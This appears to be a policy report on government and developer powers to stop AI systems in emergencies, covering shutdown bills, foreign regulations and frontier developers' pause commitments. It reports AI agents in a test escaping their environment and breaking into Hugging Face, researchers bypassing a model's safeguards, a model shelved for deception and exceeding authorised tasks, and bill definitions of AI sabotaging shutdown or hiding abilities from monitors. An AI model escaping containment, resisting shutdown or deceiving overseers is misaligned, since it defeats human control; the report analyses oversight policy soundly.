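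In 972 of the incidents, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. Perez's count of stops excludes apologies, lawsuits and withdrawals after the harm was complete. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from a company's own decision, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 came from technical cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

In 340 of the incidents without a stop, somebody already had the means to stop the system and did not use them. OpenAI's decision of 27 June looks like a case of this kind. In the other 632 a stop was possible, but either the legal authority or the technical capacity was missing:

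| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Share missing legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The 80% figure for incidents without a stop probably overstates how often AI systems go unstopped in general. The database covers only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a system that a company quietly shut down before it did harm.

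The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements under a fixed procedure and personally decided those involving autonomous systems or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

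The split between legal and technical gaps is even less reliable, because Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it. The split also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar material on online platforms as a legal gap because the main things missing were a duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. But no technology can reliably screen out such material in advance, so another researcher could reasonably call many of these gaps technical. That would lower the legal share for economic, societal and informational harms but leave it largely unchanged for physical harms.

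For systems that act over many steps with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to conclude that an authority with power over AI agents like the ones OpenAI was testing would usually lack a working means to stop them.

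## Laws and bills that let a government order a shutdown

Two bills in the House of Representatives would create a specific power to switch off a dangerous AI model, which the Commerce Department lacked in June 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give this power to the secretary of homeland security, and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give it to the secretary of commerce. Neither is law. Authorities in the European Union, China, South Korea and Vietnam can already stop some AI systems or services, but most of their powers cover what a company offers to the public, not what it runs internally.

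### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect networks and critical infrastructure.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offers the system to others, for example as an online service. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' earnings. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

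Read literally, the bill's revenue test would exclude a model in its first calendar year, when its dangers are least familiar. The $500 million must come from "such technology" in the previous year, and a new model has no earnings from that year. Claude Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the government acted. The department could argue that "technology" means a company's whole line of models. It could also clarify this by rule, since the secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The bill may also not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights but does not host the model.

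### What companies would have to build

The secretary would have 90 days to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would have to consider whether these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure, too. The final rule could omit the milder steps, because the secretary would only have to consider them.

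The bill does not define "shut down", which is a problem when the system is an AI agent. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these, so an order to the developer alone may not shut down all six. Perez notes that none of the bill's measures covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

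### When the secretary could give an order

The secretary could act only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Neither of them would have a veto. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
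- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Much of this legislation is very broad. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a loss-of-control scenario as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the definition does not specify a level of risk or harm. One example is a system that changes its safety restrictions without authorisation, so a coding assistant that switched off a minor check might qualify. The main safeguard against overreaction would be the requirement that the government's order be proportionate.

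The power is narrow in another way, because the secretary cannot use it on a forecast of harm alone. If a company discovered that its released model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the secretary would have to wait for an incident before acting.

The bill does not list pausing training among the four actions that companies must be able to carry out. Under the bill, an order "may include" any of those actions, which leaves some room for others. The secretary might therefore order a pause in training, but the company could argue in court that Congress meant the list to be complete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, avoided this uncertainty. Perez points out that its definition of a full shutdown expressly included the training run and every derivative of the model under the developer's control.

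### What would follow an order

The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it had complied. The secretary would have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

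A company that objected would have 48 hours to petition the secretary, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition left unanswered would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.

The order would have no expiry date and no condition for ending it. A company that repaired its model in the third month would have missed both the 48-hour deadline for a petition and the 60-day deadline for going to court, and the bill gives it no other procedure for asking the secretary to lift the order.

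Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion over a year. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days, although a much larger company might be able to pay for some time. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

One clause could weaken these penalties by excusing a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. The wording seems to cover even a shutdown mechanism that fails when the secretary orders its use, though the drafters may have had only small faults in mind. OpenAI needed nine days in July to find and stop every version of its research model. Under this clause, it could have taken 30 days without penalty if it could blame a defect.

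### Why the bill might miss the Hugging Face intrusion

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and a week before OpenAI traced it to its own test. So the drafters could not have known the full story, which may explain why the bill fits the incident badly.

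The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could reply that its test was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

A second obstacle is that most of the agents ran on a research model. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and OpenAI had not released this model. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release but which had earned nothing in 2025.

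Some exception for testing is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and companies would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident. But a narrower exception would be enough. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them, except during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A federal bill with similar wording would probably still have covered the intrusion, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would attack another company.

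The bill would not have helped officials in June either. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but they did so in a test, and the government never identified anyone who was harmed.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If that fails, he would have to reintroduce it, but he would have more influence, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will hold the majority in the new Congress.

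### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

One section of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Most of the bill deals with safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four other sponsors and shows that the bill went to the committees on energy and commerce and on science.

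The risk may be present or impending, so the secretary would not have to wait for harm. It must also be severe, which means a risk that the model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model's contribution could be helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

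An order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment, so it could have halted OpenAI's tests and the training of its research model in July. But the secretary would have had to show a foreseeable risk of harm far worse than a break-in at one company.

It is less clear how the bill would have applied to Fable 5. Anthropic's main argument in June was that weaker models could do what the Amazon report described. That argument might help under the FRONTIER Act, because assistance with a cyber weapon counts only if the assistance is not publicly available. But the bill's separate exception for public information covers only information available from a source "other than a foundation model". A court might conclude that a developer cannot excuse its own model by showing that a rival's model offers the same assistance.

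The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent to wait, the secretary could act at once and explain why in writing. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

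Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final one. A company could lose the use of a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and if the secretary then let the order lapse, no court could rule on whether the evidence had justified it. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an earlier appeal, but its orders might never expire.

The secretary would have no separate power to order repairs. If a repair could remove the danger, the order would have to describe it, and the secretary could make the restriction apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, an order might bar the developer from offering the model until it installs a certain filter. The developer could make the repair or leave the model switched off. This is stop power with conditions and falls short of direction power, although a company that needed the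 model back would have little choice but to make the repair.

The rules on lifting an order are unusually detailed. Each order must state the criteria for ending it, whereas Anthropic had no such criteria to work towards in June. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its criteria or the imminent risk has passed. The developer could apply to have it lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days.

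An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by making a slightly different copy. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, half the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years. Unlike Lieu's bill, the emergency section does not require the developer to preserve the weights or the secretary to verify compliance. The licensed private assessors that the largest developers would have to hire might do some of that work. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, so the government would not depend entirely on the company to warn it.

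This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. That would have given Anthropic a strong argument against the June directive, though officials could have said they were protecting sensitive technology rather than responding to a catastrophic risk.

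As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

### State laws that require only reports

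The laws at stake in that dispute include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which lets a government order a shutdown. Perez found that both require developers to report critical safety incidents, and that the only injunction available under SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's will go to an office in its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But neither law specifies what the recipient should do next or gives it the power to intervene. A state official who received a report like the one OpenAI could have made on 27 June would have had to either persuade the company to stop or look for that power in another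 law.

### Britain's proposal to shut down data centres

In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it makes available. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

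The proposal pays more attention to preparation than either American bill. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. If an operator broke these rules, officials could receive powers to close the premises and turn the systems off themselves. The operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Before resuming work, a data centre would also have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The amendment does not specify who would decide whether it had done enough.

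Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, backed the amendment partly because it could help if somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. It may not help in that case, because it covers AI systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which apparently excludes a model that a developer is still testing internally.

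Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that members of the House of Lords also called for emergency shutdown powers. The government rejected the idea in September. Ministers argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposted a BBC report. That is a good objection to cutting off British users of an American model, but it is weaker when the dangerous system runs in a British data centre, because a shutdown there could interrupt an attack even if other copies existed abroad.

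In October the government tabled an amendment of its own. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand AI-related security incidents and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This access could help officials recognise an emergency, but it is not a power to order a shutdown.

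### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It may "request" that a company restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Perez explains that such a request is binding in practice, because a company that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

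The Act also requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to have a stop button or something similar. Only the people overseeing the system may use it, and no public authority can order them to. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and a recall can include disabling it. But they may give the company up to 15 working days to act on a system that breaks the rules, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted only days.

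It is disputed whether the Act covers a company's internal tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers believed the exemption covered such testing. Article 55 could support the opposite view, because it requires developers of the most capable models to deal with risks from development as well as from sale or use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is doubtful whether a model's accidental escape onto the internet counts as such testing.

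If the Commission won this argument, it could demand information and perhaps impose fines. But its recall power concerns a model's availability on the market, and OpenAI had never put the research model there.

### China, South Korea and Vietnam

Chinese regulators usually take lesser measures before they shut a service down. Under 2023 rules on generative AI services, they can warn a company, criticise it publicly and order it to correct a fault by a set date. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the circumstances are serious. Newer rules on humanlike chatbots, in force since July 2026, are closer to an emergency plan. Providers must prepare an emergency response and plan how to end the service securely. If they discover a major security threat, they must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Perez thinks the Chinese rules mainly serve to control information,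 which helps explain why they target services rather than the models behind them.

South Korea has a more direct power. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But no single agency is responsible for preparing for such a request. Perez doubts that the arrangement could work in a real emergency. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

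### What the existing laws leave out

Perez's survey covers forty instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Seven have a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law is a marginal case. It requires a company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Perez acknowledges that the survey is probably not exhaustive, and counts an instrument even if it only lets a regulator suspend a service.

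Of the seven, only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean laws provide a way to stop a running system. None of the forty covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agent runs on. The British amendment would have partly filled that gap.

| Law or proposal | Who gives the order | What must happen first | What stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident outside testing | Inference, user access or the whole system | Not stated |
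| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use | Lapses after 45 or 90 days unless renewed, or earlier if the developer meets stated criteria |
| British amendment (proposal) | A government minister | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk | A data centre or the AI systems it makes available | After an incident report and preventive steps |
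| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The Commission decides to act | The model's availability on the EU market | Not stated |
| China's 2023 rules | Regulators | Refusal to correct a fault, or serious circumstances | The service | Not stated |
| South Korea's older law | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or service | Not stated |
| Vietnam's AI law | State agencies | A serious incident | The system | Not stated |

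The last column reflects the most consistent omission Perez found, which is that no instrument in the survey establishes who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. The EU AI Act comes closest to describing a safe end to a stop. It requires a stop button that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", but does not define that state.

Perez recommends that every emergency order include its reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows that it is still necessary, and specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the developer has met them. The FRONTIER Act would satisfy most of these recommendations, but it has no independent certifier. The secretary who wrote the conditions would also decide whether the developer had met them.

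## What AI developers have promised so far

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appeared to have promised to let an outside body decide, in an emergency, whether its models keep running or training. Developers have mostly promised restraint, meaning that they will stop themselves. More recently, they have also promised access, which lets outsiders examine models and evidence but not overrule the company. A handover commitment would go further by making the outsider's decision binding on the company. Some developers support laws that would give a government this kind of power, but that support does not oblige them to do anything today.

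### From the OpenAI charter to the Seoul commitments

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety.

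This clause would have required OpenAI to give up more than any promise it has made since. But it would have benefited another developer rather than a public authority, and OpenAI would have judged for itself whether that developer was careful enough and close enough to success. The charter also left the details to case-by-case agreements, so the two organisations would have had to negotiate while they were still competing. There is no sign that OpenAI ever invoked the clause.

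Starting in 2023, developers tied their promises to what their own models could do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, called these "if-then commitments" in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay development or deployment until it does. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could offer such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and could store its weights only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.

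Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on such a rule. Those who expected the ability soon would get safeguards soon, and those who doubted it would ever arrive would expect to pay for little more than testing. He also hoped that companies would try out rules that regulators could later enforce. It is hard to establish that the "if" has happened. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, so developers use easier tests and have to guess how much the results reveal.

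In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them.

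Each company would set its own thresholds and assess whether its safeguards were adequate. Home governments could contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders took part.

Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight included conditions for halting deployment, and seven included conditions for halting development. The policies of Cohere, Nvidia and xAI had neither, although Cohere and xAI had signed in Seoul.

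### How the halting conditions have changed

The three leading developers have all rewritten the clauses that commit them to stop. Karnofsky's essay quotes the early wording from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's.

| Developer | Early wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind | July 2026: "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two competitive situations |
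| OpenAI | 2023: only models that score "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further" | April 2025: at the Critical level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development" |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: "put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protocols | February 2025: the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" |

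Anthropic's change is the largest. Its current policy promises a delay only for models that it considers "highly capable", meaning that they have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Even then, one of two things must be true of its competitors:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
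- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is arguably when a promise to stop matters most. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

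The threshold for automating research has already become relevant. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it met if the pace of AI progress doubled, or was expected to double, as long as automation was a plausible cause and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic specified that AI's contribution would not count if the overall pace stayed constant or slowed.

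Four months later Anthropic told investors that it had met even this narrower test. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its securities filing of 10 November, which based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and not on current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, since the filing was about future models. But meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to delay anything. A delay was required only if the company was also clearly ahead or its competitors were being careful, and after the events of the summer it would have had trouble showing either.

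Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model with a "Critical" capability. The company weakened its release rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new rules, it could release a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

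OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

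According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed the company to pausing development at this point. So the two-week pause in reinforcement learning is some evidence that the promise worked. But OpenAI decided how long to wait, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time. Axios explained that models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. A company may have good reasons to update old thresholds, but outsiders get little assurance from a threshold that the company can change once its models reach it.

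Google DeepMind never promised a definite halt. Its first framework let it add further tests or other protocols instead, and by 2025 a halt was only one possible response. The company published version 3.1 in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the changes, welcomes stronger security against insiders and well-resourced attackers. But it calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

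### Whether the companies have kept their promises

The advocacy group ARI concludes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their safety commitments within two years. ARI wants binding federal standards, so it has a reason to stress failures, but the developers' own documents largely support that conclusion.

Some lapses were small. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged the effect on safety minimal, and in its next policy it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

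Other changes removed obligations before they could cause trouble for the developer. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. Anthropic may be right, but it did not need any outsider's agreement to make the change.

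The February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the original promise to pause, caused a bigger argument. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer gave any weight to such promises from AI companies. People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. A participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees warning that the policy might change as they learned more, but not that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, so it broke no rule by doing so, but people who had relied on the promise to pause lost the assurance they thought they had.

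Developers have also held models back when no outsider could force them to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

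Anthropic similarly paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disclosed a delay in training.

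These decisions probably cost OpenAI and Anthropic money, and they suggest that developers will sometimes stop for safety. They also show the limits of self-restraint as a safeguard, since both companies stopped when their own managers thought they should. A handover commitment is for cases where the managers want to continue and somebody else thinks they should stop. The record of rewritten rules is less encouraging about those cases.

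Stopping also requires preparation. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared eight developers' plans for keeping their systems under control. It found no public plan at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and an early sketch without technical details at Google DeepMind. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, reported detailed emergency preparations, in its answers to the institute's survey rather than in a published plan.

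Z.ai said that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and quickly disable particular abilities, such as web browsing. It also reported holding at least one full live drill in the previous year and having a written emergency plan that defined a trigger, named an incident commander and included a round-the-clock duty roster. An outside authority would want these preparations in place, but the institute had no evidence of them beyond the company's statements. Even 12 hours might be too slow, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours.

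Since the survey came out a year ago, OpenAI has published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which has sections on detecting critical safety incidents, responding to them and reporting them to outsiders. The company's slow reporting of the Medicare breach suggests that a published procedure is not enough to ensure prompt reporting.

### Access without a veto

AI developers have promised outsiders more access but have weakened their promises to restrain themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI now have embedded evaluators, and the commitments Anthropic made to the government on 30 June consist mostly of access and information, but none of these arrangements lets outsiders stop a model.

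Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, Anthropic's rules require it to show the full version to at least one independent reviewer. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and may publish criticism but not confidential details. Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days.

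Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to develop or deploy. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the outside reviewer receives it within a week of that. Anthropic may therefore have made its decision before the outside reviewer sees the report. It hopes eventually to have the review completed before the board and the trust consider the report, but even then it would not have to follow the reviewer's advice.

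The trust comes closer to sharing in the decision, because Anthropic needs its approval for decisions that Anthropic justifies by the risks rivals already create. But Anthropic could avoid this requirement by relying on a different justification. The trust is also part of Anthropic's own governance, and the officer who interprets the policy is an Anthropic employee.

### The laws that developers say they want

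In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that society should have more say over the pace of AI. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. Earlier that week OpenAI had published a proposal for a federal law, arguing that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

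OpenAI's proposal would leave the decision to release a model with the company, according to a clause-by-clause analysis by Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the results. The proposal does not define "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. The main penalty for a company that ignored a bad result would be legal liability after serious harm, and the proposal covers that liability in only a single general principle.

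Anthropic's proposal, released eight days later, would give the government much more power. Khan compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. Models would have to pass tests, and the government could block or reverse the deployment of those that failed. Reversal matters because a model's dangers may become clear only after release. But these powers over deployment would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests in July.

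Google has also published a proposal for federal legislation, according to ARI. The group found that no current proposal, from the three companies or anyone else, would require a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

By September Amodei had concluded that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on developers to slow down. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed only to accepting the evaluators.

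Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more sceptical and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race. A company in the lead may benefit from a slowdown even if its proposal is sincere, which is a good reason to have someone else set the pace.

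In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the overall pace of development. He described Anthropic's recent actions as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and hoped to formalise them later. He still thought that completely halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller policy on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

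OpenAI had moved in the same direction in October, when its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among developers combined with government intervention, and promised detailed proposals soon. On the day of Amodei's sequel, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

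An agreement among developers is still only a proposal, but it would be a stronger promise than any OpenAI has in force, because a company could no longer rewrite its limits alone. It would also give each company's rivals a say over its models, and the companies might all prefer a higher limit. For the agreement to become a handover commitment, an outside authority would have to judge the safeguards.

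The events of June show that a company's preferred law is a poor guide to what it will do before that law exists. Anthropic had just proposed a statutory power to reverse deployments, but it withdrew Fable 5 only under a legal order. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 on request, although it wanted an evaluator with no power to block a release. Anthropic could still turn its proposal into a handover commitment by naming a body whose written findings it would obey until Congress acts.

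## How regulators take over failing banks

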